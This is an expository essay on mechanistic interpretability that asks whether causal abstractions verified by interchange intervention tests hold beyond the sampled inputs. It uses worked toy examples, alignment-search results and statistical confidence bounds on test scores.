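# Whether Verified Causal Abstractions Hold Beyond the Tested Input Distribution

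## What an interchange test measures and on which inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their answers. Anyone who has a network's weights can follow every multiplication from input to output, but there are millions or billions of these steps, and listing them doesn't explain what the network is doing. So researchers propose a short algorithm that a person can follow, and then have to check whether the network computes its answers that way or only happens to give the same answers.

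A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the algorithm (setting one of its intermediate values by hand) and the matching interventions on the network give matching results. The idea comes from the formal study of causal models. The technique for testing it on neural networks comes mostly from papers published from 2021 to 2023 by Atticus Geiger and his co-authors.

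In practice, researchers run the test on a sample of inputs and report one percentage. What readers can infer from that percentage about rare, unusual or adversarial inputs depends on how the researchers drew the sample.

### From an algorithm to a score

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method on a network that takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. A person might add x and y, keep the total in mind and then add z. As variables and rules:

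S = x + y

output = S + z

This program is the high-level model. The network may not work this way. It could add y and z first, or all three at once, and give the same answers.

An alignment maps the variables of the high-level model to the parts of the network's internal state that supposedly represent them. Here it might map S to one hidden unit (unit A) and z to another.

To test the pairing of S with unit A, we can use (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In the high-level model, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source, so replacing the base's S with the source's changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. To make the same replacement in the network, we run it on the source and record unit A, then run it on the base, overwrite unit A with the recorded value, and let the rest of the computation continue. This is called an interchange intervention. The pairing passes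 if the network outputs 12. If the network still outputs 6, unit A had no influence on the answer, however well its value tracks x + y. We intervene because a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity off the internal state, can succeed on information that the network never uses.

One passing pair is weak evidence. Geiger and colleagues require the two outputs to agree for every choice of base and source, and the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method likewise requires agreement "on all inputs" for a variable and a hidden state to line up. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000,000 ordered pairs, so a computer can test them all, but most real tasks have far too many pairs for that.

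Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) turns the all-or-nothing condition into a score, the share of base-source pairs on which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define IIA over every ordered pair of inputs, but often approximate it with randomly sampled pairs because there are so many.

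They also give a small example, in which every possible intervention is tested, that shows what IIA adds to ordinary accuracy. A network takes two truth values and outputs whether both are true, and it is right on all four inputs. The high-level model keeps one variable for each input and then combines them. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and swapping either variable gives 32 interventions. Six fail, so IIA is 81.25%. The network outputs "true" only when its two hidden values sum to more than 1. In one of the failures, the values after the swap are 0.45 and 0.55, which sum to exactly 1, so the network outputs "false" when the high-level model outputs "true". The network is therefore right on every input even though its hidden values do not behave like two clean truth values when recombined.

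### What the test samples

IIA computed on a sample of pairs estimates an average over the distribution the pairs were drawn from. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines IIA as the expected rate of agreement under a chosen probability distribution over interventions. This test distribution covers the base inputs, the source inputs, and the choice of which variables to swap.

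An interchange score also depends on how the test chooses the variables to swap, and this is easy to overlook. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, considers a test that swaps each high-level variable independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1, the score measures how well the abstraction holds under mild changes to the internal state. At 0.5 the changes are much more severe, although both scores would be reported under the same name. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a test measures only ordinary accuracy if the base and source are always the same input.

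The inputs usually come from a template, with limits that suit the model. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of saying whether a price lies between two bounds. They drew the amounts uniformly from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. They kept the gap between the bounds within 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because the model made errors outside that range. Two hypotheses built on checking a boundary reached an IIA at or above the model's own 85% accuracy on the task, while two rival hypotheses peaked at around 0.72. A random alignment already scores about 0.5 for the boundary hypotheses and 0.6 for the rivals, so the rivals beat it by only about 0.12. The main test covered only prices under ten dollars and gaps within the chosen range, so Wu and colleagues tried other inputs and instructions in separate experiments.

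Interchange tests commonly leave out inputs that the model gets wrong. In their original case study, on a dataset of logically complicated sentence pairs, Geiger, Lu and their co-authors sampled 1,000 examples, kept only those that the network labelled correctly, and tested all ordered pairs of them. They did not expect every pair to pass, so they looked for the largest subset of examples within which every pair did, and they state that their analysis is valid only on such subsets. Five years later, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, also restrict the input space to correctly answered inputs before testing. They have a good reason, which is to separate failures of the interpretation from ordinary mistakes by the model. But the filter also removes inputs on which the network does something unexpected, and anyone who hopes to learn from the explanation how the network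 might misbehave would want to keep those.

A "verified" causal abstraction is one that passed the interchange tests researchers ran. It may still fail on input pairs outside the test distribution, or on pairs inside it that the sample missed.

### An adder that passes and fails

A variant of the three-digit adder shows how much this can matter. Suppose unit A carries min(x + y, 9), which equals the running total up to 9 and then stays at 9. Unit B carries the overflow, max(x + y − 9, 0), and a third unit carries z. The output is the sum of all three units. Since A and B always add up to x + y, the network answers all 1,000 inputs correctly. A researcher who has not noticed B proposes the high-level model above and aligns S with unit A alone.

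After an interchange intervention on A, the network outputs

min(x + y of the source, 9) + overflow of the base + z of the base

while the high-level model predicts

x + y of the source + z of the base.

The source's x + y equals its capped total plus its overflow, so the two outputs agree exactly when the base and source have the same overflow.

If the test uses only digits from 0 to 4, there are 125 inputs and 15,625 ordered pairs. The largest possible x + y is 8, so the overflow is always zero and every pair passes. IIA is 100%, with no sampling error because the test covers every pair.

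When x and y range over all ten digits, 55 of their 100 combinations have a sum of 9 or less and hence no overflow. Base and source therefore both have zero overflow in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of pairs. Nine combinations give an overflow of 1, eight give 2, and so on down to a single combination (9 and 9) that gives 9. Base and source have the same positive overflow in (81 + 64 + 49 + 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) / 10,000 = 2.85% of pairs. IIA is the sum of the two percentages, 33.1%, or 331,000 passing pairs in a million.

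A typical failure has (1, 2, 3) as base and (7, 8, 6) as source. The high-level model predicts 15 + 3 = 18, but the network outputs 12 because the interchange sets unit A to 9 and leaves unit B at the base's zero. Geiger and colleagues explain the general cause in *Causal Abstraction*. When two inputs produce the same value at the aligned place but different values of the high-level variable, the abstraction relation does not hold for that alignment. Here x = 4, y = 5 and x = 7, y = 8 both set unit A to 9, though their sums are 9 and 15.

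Most failed swaps in the adder leave the network in a state that some ordinary input also produces, so they can't be dismissed as artifacts of unrealistic states. These failures make up 46.65% of all pairs and include the example just given, where A at 9 and B at zero is how the network represents a sum of 9. In another 20.25% of pairs, the base overflows and the source has a sum below 9, so the swap leaves a positive overflow next to an unfilled unit A, which no input ever causes. A low IIA does not mean that the network will give wrong answers, and this network never does, but it does mean that the proposed explanation is wrong about how the network produces them.

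Each of the three sampled ingredients can move the score by itself:

| Base inputs | Source inputs | Variable swapped | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits 0–4 | digits 0–4 | x + y | 100% |
| digits 0–4 | all digits | x + y | 55% |
| all digits | all digits | x + y | 33.1% |
| digits 5–9 | digits 5–9 | x + y | 13.6% |
| all digits | all digits | x + y or z, with equal chance | 66.55% |

The last row is higher than the third only because half the tests now swap z, which always works. The network, the high-level model and the alignment are the same throughout.

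### Learned alignments, circuits and resample ablation

The researcher in the example picked unit A by hand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the alignment instead. DAS rotates the internal state into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between source and base, and rotates back. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs match the high-level model as often as possible, while the network and the high-level model stay frozen. The rotation matters because a variable is often represented by a combination of units. One small network takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. On this network, DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA, while a brute-force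 search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. The IIA figures in the paper's tables are from training data, for the best of three runs.

DAS could find a direction in the adder that works on all digits if its training data included digits above 4. It treats units A and B as two coordinates and swaps along a direction at angle t to the A axis. If the source differs from the base by a in unit A and by b in unit B, the swap changes the output by (cos t + sin t)(a cos t + b sin t), and a correct swap must change it by a + b. On digits 0 to 4, b is always zero, so the swap is correct both at 0 degrees (unit A alone) and at 45 degrees (A and B in equal parts). On all digits, only 45 degrees works. Both directions score 100% on the small digits, so training on those digits gives gradient descent no reason to prefer 45 degrees.

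Other work starts from the network's components and identifies circuits, which are subsets of components that researchers claim carry out a given task. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) isolates the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete a sentence with the right name. If John and Mary have gone to a store and the sentence ends with "John gave a drink to", the model adds "Mary". The paper's criteria are that the circuit does the task as well as the whole model, contains all the components the model uses for the task, and contains no others. All three criteria are relative to the task, which in practice is a set of prompts.

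Resample ablation, a common way to test such claims, replaces a component's output with its output on another input to see whether the component matters. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) does this to everything outside the circuit, using a corrupted prompt that would lead the model to a very different answer. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit counts as faithful. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) makes only the replacements that the hypothesis implies should preserve the behaviour, then measures whether they do. Both tests depend on the chosen prompts and replacement inputs, so they have a test distribution, as IIA does.

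### Three questions about coverage

After an explanation passes its test, the least demanding question about generalization is whether the result would hold on fresh draws from the same distribution. A large enough random sample can answer this, with confidence bounds on the IIA to show how far off the estimate may be. Scores on the data used to train the alignment, like those in the DAS tables, do not settle the question.

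It is harder to tell whether the result holds on shifted inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that the test distribution rarely or never produces. The adder's perfect score on small digits is completely reliable for small digits but cannot be used to predict the score on large ones, and testing more small digits would not have changed that. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for circuits, scoring each one on the prompt variant that produced it and then separately on other variants, such as sentences with three people instead of two. Shifted inputs can also occur within the test distribution but be too rare to affect the score much. If only one input in a thousand had an x + y above 9, the adder would score at least 99.8%, even though the hypothesis would fail on every pair in which one input overflows and the other does not.

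The most demanding question is whether the result holds on every input in the explanation's stated domain. A claim that it does is a worst-case guarantee, which a single failing pair refutes and no number of passing samples proves. IIA is an average, but *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, also presents an older proposal by Sander Beckers and co-authors that takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions. Even a perfect score on swaps is limited, because a swap can only insert values that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls the resulting weaker relation interchange abstraction. For the adder, a computer can answer the worst-case question by brute force, one million pairs at a time. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^94 possible prompts of twenty tokens, too many to check this way.

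## Theoretical reasons an abstraction can hold on some inputs only

Some limits on what an interchange test shows come from the definition of causal abstraction, so better sampling would not remove them. Every claim of causal abstraction is relative to a set of inputs and interventions that the person making the claim chooses.

### Which inputs the definitions cover

In the formal theory, the network and the high-level model are both causal models, meaning collections of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The most general relation between two such models is exact transformation, which needs two maps. The map τ translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model, and the map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The condition is that

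τ(state of the network after intervention i) = state of the high-level model after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω translates. Inputs have no separate place in this condition. Giving a network an input means setting its input variables, which is itself an intervention, so "for every input" is part of "for every intervention". A researcher who lets ω translate only a few interventions gets a condition that is easy to meet.

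Constructive abstraction is stricter. It assigns each high-level variable its own non-overlapping group of low-level variables, and it must hold under every intervention that sets whole groups to values with a high-level meaning. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, these interventions always include the interchange interventions for every input. They also include nested ones, in which the inserted value comes from a run that had its own interchange. A constructive abstraction must therefore hold on the whole input space. But the researcher decides what that space is, and for a task about prices it could be all prices or only those under ten dollars.

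Few networks match a simple algorithm exactly, so in practice researchers need a definition of abstraction that allows for degrees. Geiger and colleagues' definition in *Causal Abstraction* leaves open how to measure the similarity of two states and which statistic to report. IIA is an average, whereas Beckers and his co-authors use the maximum.

An example from *Causal Abstraction* shows how much the average and maximum error can differ. The low-level model adds two whole numbers. The high-level model only handles multiples of ten, so it rounds each number down before adding. When the low-level sum is also rounded down for comparison, the two results differ by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits. The average error is therefore 4.5 and the maximum is 10. If a test used only numbers ending in 0 to 4, both would be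 zero, so taking the maximum does not help if the test set leaves out the inputs where the models disagree.

### A wrong explanation that passes on equal inputs

A small network shows what can go wrong when the input set is narrow. It has two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so the output depends only on X1.

Suppose the network only receives inputs in which X1 = X2, so the only possible inputs are (0,0) and (1,1). The proposed high-level model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. This describes the network fairly if Y1 stands for X1. If Y1 is instead aligned with X2, while Y2 and Y3 keep their sensible alignments with X3 and X5, the explanation attributes the output to an input that the network ignores.

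This wrong explanation passes every check. For each of the two inputs, a researcher can leave the network alone, set X3 to 0, or set X3 to 1, which makes six cases. On input (0,0) with X3 set to 1, for instance, the network outputs 1, and the high-level model with Y2 set to 1 also outputs 1. The other five cases match too. Interchange interventions on X3 succeed on all four ordered pairs of inputs, so IIA is 100%. The trouble appears only when the inputs differ:

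| Input (X1, X2) | Network's output | Prediction of the wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

If all four inputs are allowed, an interchange on X3 makes the network output the source's X1, while the high-level model predicts the source's X2. These two values agree on half of the 16 ordered pairs, so IIA falls to 50%.

Neither a larger sample nor a stricter statistic would have caught the mistake on equal inputs. X1 and X2 are the same function of the input there, so the right and wrong alignments are the same map and differ only in name. Changing X2 alone to 1 would expose the error, but doing that on (0,0) puts the network in the state that the input (0,1) produces, which the restriction to equal inputs excludes.

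One of two reasonable responses is that the explanation was unfaithful all along, even on equal inputs, because it names the wrong cause, and that the failures on (1,0) and (0,1) are only a symptom. Two models can give the same outputs on some set of inputs and still work differently, and knowing how they differ is what makes it possible to predict behaviour on a new input.

The other response is that an explanation that holds on a narrow set of inputs is acceptable if it states the restriction. Networks do learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they meet and fail on adversarial ones. Someone may well want an explanation of the typical case, and here that explanation should state the condition X1 = X2. The reply is that the condition makes the predictions correct but does not make X2 the cause of the output.

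I think both responses are right about different uses of an explanation. The condition is enough for someone who wants to predict outputs and can guarantee that the inputs will always be equal. But if they want to know what will happen when that guarantee breaks, or which input to control, the explanation is wrong and the condition only marks where the error will start to matter. Stating the condition also requires knowing it. A reader can see it in this example because there are only five variables, but a researcher who tests a language model on templated prompts may not notice that two features of the prompts always occur together.

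Given any network, an explanation that has passed on some set of inputs, and one input outside that set, we can build a second network that is identical except that its output rule adds 1 to the answer on that input. Every test on the original set, including tests with interventions, gives the same result for both networks, yet the explanation is false for the second. Passing tests on one set of inputs therefore implies nothing about any other input unless we add an assumption about the kind of network.

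### Alignments flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Whether an abstraction holds depends on the alignment as well as the inputs. Distributed alignment search considers only rotations of the internal state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows the alignment to be any reversible function, however complicated. It proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network with respect to the interventions that researchers actually use. These interventions insert values that the network reaches on some input or after an earlier swap.

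The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of text and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own with at least one left over in each layer.
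- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The last assumption means that the network and the algorithm agree on every output. The theorem therefore implies that, for a network that adds, an interchange test with unlimited alignments cannot distinguish one way of adding from another. It does not imply that the network is really multiplying.

The proof constructs the alignment. Each input produces a distinct internal state, and these states are countable while the real numbers are not. The states can therefore be re-described in new coordinates so that each coordinate identifies the whole state, and any one coordinate then determines the value of any variable in the algorithm. An interchange replaces one coordinate of the base with the same coordinate of the source. This gives a combination that no input produces, because one coordinate now identifies the source and the others identify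 the base. The alignment can map such combinations to any unused internal state, and the construction chooses one that makes the rest of the network output exactly what the algorithm predicts, so the alignment in effect stores the right answers.

The theorem covers all possible inputs, so it is stronger than a claim that a flexible alignment can fit a sample. However, it guarantees only that such an alignment exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The construction requires complete knowledge of how the network responds to every input, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

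They tried learning one anyway, using a reversible neural network as the alignment. One test was the name-completion task from the work on GPT-2 small's circuit. The high-level model has a single variable for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, the learned alignments reached near-perfect IIA even when the models' weights were still random and the models could not do the task, so the alignment itself must have been doing much of the computation. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

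On the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. IIA stayed around 50% for this algorithm even with the flexible alignment. They think the alignment network was too small, since the first object's identity does seem to be present in the internal state.

If a flexible alignment can memorize, the evidence should generally come from inputs that weren't used to fit it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how those inputs differ from the ones that were. In the main sentence experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences, and even a random network could reach near-perfect IIA on the test set. When the researchers tested on entirely different names, they could no longer find a working alignment for the random network with 410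 million parameters, while the trained version still reached perfect IIA with a flexible alignment and fairly high IIA with a linear one.

Even for a trained network, a score on held-out inputs can fail to identify which algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues tested this with two algorithms, "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)", where a, b and c each indicate whether a certain pair of objects is equal. The algorithms always give the same output but use different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With linear alignments, the correct algorithm scored perfectly at the layer where they had installed it, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With flexible alignments, the gap almost vanished in the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly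 in the second. The test inputs were new but came from the same distribution as the training inputs.

Restricting alignments to linear ones clearly helped here, but linear alignments can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, as small recurrent networks sometimes do. The restriction limits what an alignment can memorize, but an alignment that fits a narrow range of inputs may still fail on a wider one. For example, a linear alignment for the three-digit adder could fit small digits perfectly and still fail on large ones.

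### Whether a compact algorithm should carry over

The theory so far gives reasons for doubt, but Geiger and colleagues set out an argument in the last part of *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network which has learned a real algorithm should keep using it on new inputs.

Their example is a child who succeeds at the same task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. Suppose the child does this in three steps: compare the first pair, compare the second pair, and compare the two results. If we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down, the same steps still work as long as the child can tell the arrows apart, so we should expect the child to succeed. Knowing the algorithm thus lets us predict how the child will do on items that were never in the test, which we cannot do from a list of past answers.

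To explain why we might expect a learning system to have an algorithm of this kind, Geiger and colleagues cite research suggesting that people and neural networks both tend to learn compressed solutions, ones with a short description. A short rule that gets every case right takes less to store than a long list of answers, and it also covers cases not on the list. They also cite evidence that networks begin to generalize at about the time algorithmic structure replaces memorized answers in their hidden layers.

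A learning process that favours short solutions is unlikely to produce the second network described above, because the network's special check for a single untested input lengthens its description without improving its performance in training. The same reasoning makes other arbitrary exceptions unlikely in practice, though they remain logically possible.

If X1 and X2 are always equal during training, a preference for compression does not favor "copy X1" over "copy X2", because both are equally short and equally accurate. An explanation can therefore name the wrong input, and it will fail as soon as the inputs differ. Compression also does not remove exceptions that are useful in training. If someone trains a network to respond differently to a rare phrase, the shortest solution that fits the training data has to include that exception.

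A system can also have an algorithm but fail to use it on a given input. The child has to recognize the arrows as things that can be the same or different and feed them into the second comparison. Geiger and colleagues explicitly require that the system be able to bring an open-ended range of inputs under the same template. If the child failed with arrows, they would conclude that the original test had not probed the general competence, and that the child's internal state stood for sameness only within some limited domain. That is a sensible way to revise the explanation after a failure, but before testing arrows, we cannot infer from success with shapes and faces whether arrows fall inside that domain.

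They also require that the parts of the network that carry the algorithm's variables be native to how the network works, and one of their examples shows why. A circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, and two intermediate variables. D1 says whether A1 equals A2. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No part of the circuit compares A3 with A4, but A3 equals A4 exactly when D1 and D2 agree. With a suitable translation, the circuit therefore counts as implementing a three-step algorithm that compares A1 with A2, compares A3 with A4, and then checks whether the two results agree. To set the result of the first comparison under this translation, a researcher has to rewrite the rule for D2 as well as overwrite D1.

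Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, since the translation allows someone to control the circuit correctly. But they do not think it always gives a good explanation. It can be a poor one for generalization because, when the comparison exists only in the translation, there is no reason to expect the circuit to work on arrows. That expectation depends on the circuit having a separate comparison that can receive them.

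Geiger and colleagues conclude that showing a network has internalized a concrete algorithm might give some confidence about new instances. I think their argument makes it more likely that an explanation extends to inputs the network treats as the same kind of thing, but it leaves open which inputs those are. They mention experiments in which linear alignments did help to predict behaviour on new variants of a task, so the question is partly empirical.

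### Robustness to nearby distributions

The definition of an abstraction can include the distribution shifts it is expected to withstand. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, do this for causal models with random noise. They call the probability distribution of the noise the environment and classify abstractions by how many environments they must hold in. An exact abstraction must hold in one fixed environment, and a uniform abstraction, an older idea of Beckers and Halpern, must hold in all of them. Learning a uniform abstraction from data is infeasible because it would take data from infinitely many environments. A robust abstraction must hold only in a chosen set of plausible environments.

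For a neural network, the closest thing to an environment is the input distribution. On this reading, a uniform abstraction would have to hold even for a distribution that puts all its weight on a single input, so it is a worst-case guarantee over all inputs.

The error in one environment, for one intervention, comes from comparing two routes. One route intervenes on the detailed model and translates the resulting distribution of states into high-level terms. The other makes the corresponding intervention on the high-level model directly. The error is the discrepancy between the two distributions that result. To get a single number, Felekis and colleagues average this error over interventions and then take the worst case over environments. Their learning method searches for the translation, a matrix T, that makes the result as small as possible:

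minimize over T: the maximum over environments in the set of [the average over interventions of the error]

The method averages over interventions for computational convenience, so it protects against a bad environment but not against a bad intervention. A rare intervention that breaks the abstraction can have little effect on the average.

The set of environments is a ball containing every distribution within a chosen radius of the observed data. The radius is measured in 2-Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving a share p of the probability by a distance d gives a distribution at most d times the square root of p away. The two-input network's test inputs are half (0,0) and half (1,1). Changing 1% of them from (0,0) to (1,0) moves a share of 0.01 by a distance of 1, so the new distribution is 0.1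 away. A ball of radius 0.1 around the test distribution contains distributions in which the two values differ in 1% of inputs, and a ball of radius 0.5 contains some in which they differ in 25%. A search over either ball would find inputs on which the wrong alignment fails and the right one does not, which no test on inputs whose two values are equal could do.

Two kinds of theoretical guarantee cover data sampled from an unknown environment and environments that follow a Gaussian distribution. Bounds on sampling error give the radius at which, for a given amount of data, the ball is likely to contain the true environment. If it does, the error in the true environment is at most the worst error in the ball. These bounds cover the difference between a sample and its source. If the source itself changes, someone has to judge how far it might move, and the guarantee depends on that judgment.

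Felekis and colleagues report that, in experiments on several problems, their method did better than existing ones when the environment shifted, when the assumed causal structure was wrong, and when the map between interventions was wrong. This is encouraging for the general idea, since ordinary methods correspond to a ball of radius zero.

The method was developed for additive noise models, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus its own random term, and for linear translations between them. The paper mentions neural network interpretability as an area where other researchers use causal abstraction. Applying the method to a trained network would raise at least two difficulties. First, the theory assumes that the random terms are independent. Two inputs that always agree violate that assumption, and so do the words of an ordinary sentence. Second, the ball requires a distance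 between inputs, and it is unclear what distance between prompts would put the dangerous ones nearby. A prompt that differs from a harmless one by a single word may cause completely different behaviour.

The third difficulty, which would remain even with a good distance, is that the worst case is taken over distributions, and each distribution averages over its inputs. Moving one input in 10,000 by a distance of 10 shifts the distribution by the same 0.1 as moving one in 100 by a distance of 1, so even a small ball contains distributions with a few very strange inputs. But with most ways of comparing distributions, a failure on one input in 10,000 barely changes the error. A robust abstraction of this kind could support a claim about how a network behaves when its typical inputs drift, but it would be little evidence about the network's behavior on a single input chosen by an adversary.

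## What a finite sample of tests can establish

Interchange tests on a language model cover only a sample of the possible input pairs. If the tests are independent draws from the test distribution, ordinary probability is enough to calculate exactly how much that sample rules out.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an explanation fails on a share p of the pairs in the test distribution. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability

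(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that coincidence would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The true rate may well be zero, but the sample can't establish that, because a rate of 2 in 10,000 would still produce no failures about 14% of the time. For n tests, the limit rises to 4.6/n at 99% confidence, or to about 4.7/n at 95% confidence if one test fails.

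Interchange tests can easily violate the independence that this calculation assumes. In their original case study, Geiger, Lu and their co-authors tested all ordered pairs of the examples they kept, and 1,000 examples make a million pairs. Suppose one input in 1,000 has a feature that breaks the explanation whenever it appears in the base or the source. About 0.2% of all possible pairs then fail. But a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such input, in which case all million pairs pass. Setting n = 1,000,000 in the formula would then give an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in a million, which is more than 600 times too low. The number of independently drawn inputs, 1,000 here, is a much safer value for n.

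The limit also applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. For the adder, 10,000 random pairs of small digits would all pass and put the failure rate on small digits below 3 in 10,000, but the failure rate over all digits is 66.9%.

The test can still limit the failure rate in use if the two distributions overlap. If no pair is more than K times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most K times the failure rate in the test, because the probability of each failing pair grows by at most a factor of K. With K = 10, a limit of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 1,000. Once K passes about 3,300, the limit is above 100% and rules out no failure rate. If someone picks one prompt and submits it every time, K equals one divided by that prompt's probability in the test, which is an extremely large number for a long prompt.

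A rare trigger shows how little a large sample can rule out. Suppose a feature turns up in one test in a billion and always breaks the explanation:

| Independent tests | 95% limit on the failure rate if all pass | Chance that the sample misses the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 99.999% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 99.9% |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 90.5% |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 36.8% |
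| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 5% |

Finding no failures in 10,000 tests is almost equally likely whether or not the trigger exists, so it is almost no evidence either way. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the same point about failure rates in general. When an event is much rarer than 1/n, its observed frequency in n samples is almost always zero, so that frequency cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

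### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Most interchange scores fall short of 100%, so researchers need an interval around the score as well as a limit for clean runs. Asiaee's method for this is Certified Interventional Fidelity. The evaluator first declares two distributions, one for inputs and one for interventions. For each draw, a score Z between 0 and 1 records how much the network and the high-level model disagree after the matching interventions. Fidelity is then

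F = 1 − (expected value of Z under the two declared distributions)

If Z is simply 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, F is the IIA.

If the evaluator decides on n tests in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives an interval of

estimate ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the allowed error, 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests this is ±1.4 percentage points, and getting down to ±1 point takes about 18,400 tests. The formula ignores how much the scores vary. It gives the same ±1.4 points to 10,000 perfect passes as to 10,000 coin flips, although for the perfect passes the zero-failure bound is only 0.03 points wide. Asiaee notes that for pass-or-fail scores evaluators can use exact binomial intervals instead, which avoid this waste.

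In practice, evaluators usually look at the score after a few hundred tests and decide whether to continue, rather than fixing n in advance. If they stop as soon as the whole interval is above 95%, each look has given them another chance at a lucky result, and the stated confidence no longer holds. A confidence sequence solves this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes, with 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²) going to size n. The resulting intervals are wider, ±3.4 points at 10,000 tests instead of ±1.4.

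A tighter version uses bets. For each candidate value m of the average score, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether each new score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The method therefore discards every m for which the gambler has reached 20 dollars, and the remaining values form the interval. When the scores hardly vary, the gambler reaches 20 dollars quickly for wrong values of m, so the interval shrinks fast. In Asiaee's experiments, this cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30. If every test passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6/n with Asiaee's cap on bets. This is about twice the zero-failure bound because the method allows testing to stop at any time.

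The first experiment used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98% accuracy. The proposed abstractions were smaller networks that kept k of the 512 units in the second hidden layer. One way of choosing these units, variance-based pruning, removes those whose activations vary least across the training images. Each test took two images, swapped each retained unit's activation between them with a fixed probability, and compared the predictions of the full and reduced networks.

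With k = 256, variance-based pruning had an estimated fidelity of 0.990 at a swap probability of 0.1, which swaps about 26 units per test. At 0.5, which swaps about 128, the estimate was 0.689, the highest of the twelve reduced networks. In the milder setting, the betting method certified a fidelity of at least 0.90 after 64 tests, while the simpler sequence needed 1,141. A certificate in that setting could be easy to obtain, however. Removing half the units at random gave an estimate of 0.954 and a certificate for 0.90 after 249 tests.

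For GPT-2 small, Asiaee evaluated circuits for the name-completion task with a recovery score instead of IIA. The test runs the model on a corrupted prompt but copies in the circuit's internal values from a clean prompt, then measures how much of the model's preference for the right name returns, on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuit of 13 attention heads, the components that move information between words, had an average recovery of 0.972. The betting method certified an average of at least 0.95 after 357 samples, while the simpler sequence had not done so after 2,000. Three heads alone averaged 0.964 and were certified at the same level after 840 samples.

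Such a certificate applies to an average of partial scores. An average of 0.95 could come from full recovery on 95% of prompts and none on the other 5%. The score also cannot go below zero, so a prompt where the copied values push the model further towards the wrong name scores the same as one where they do nothing.

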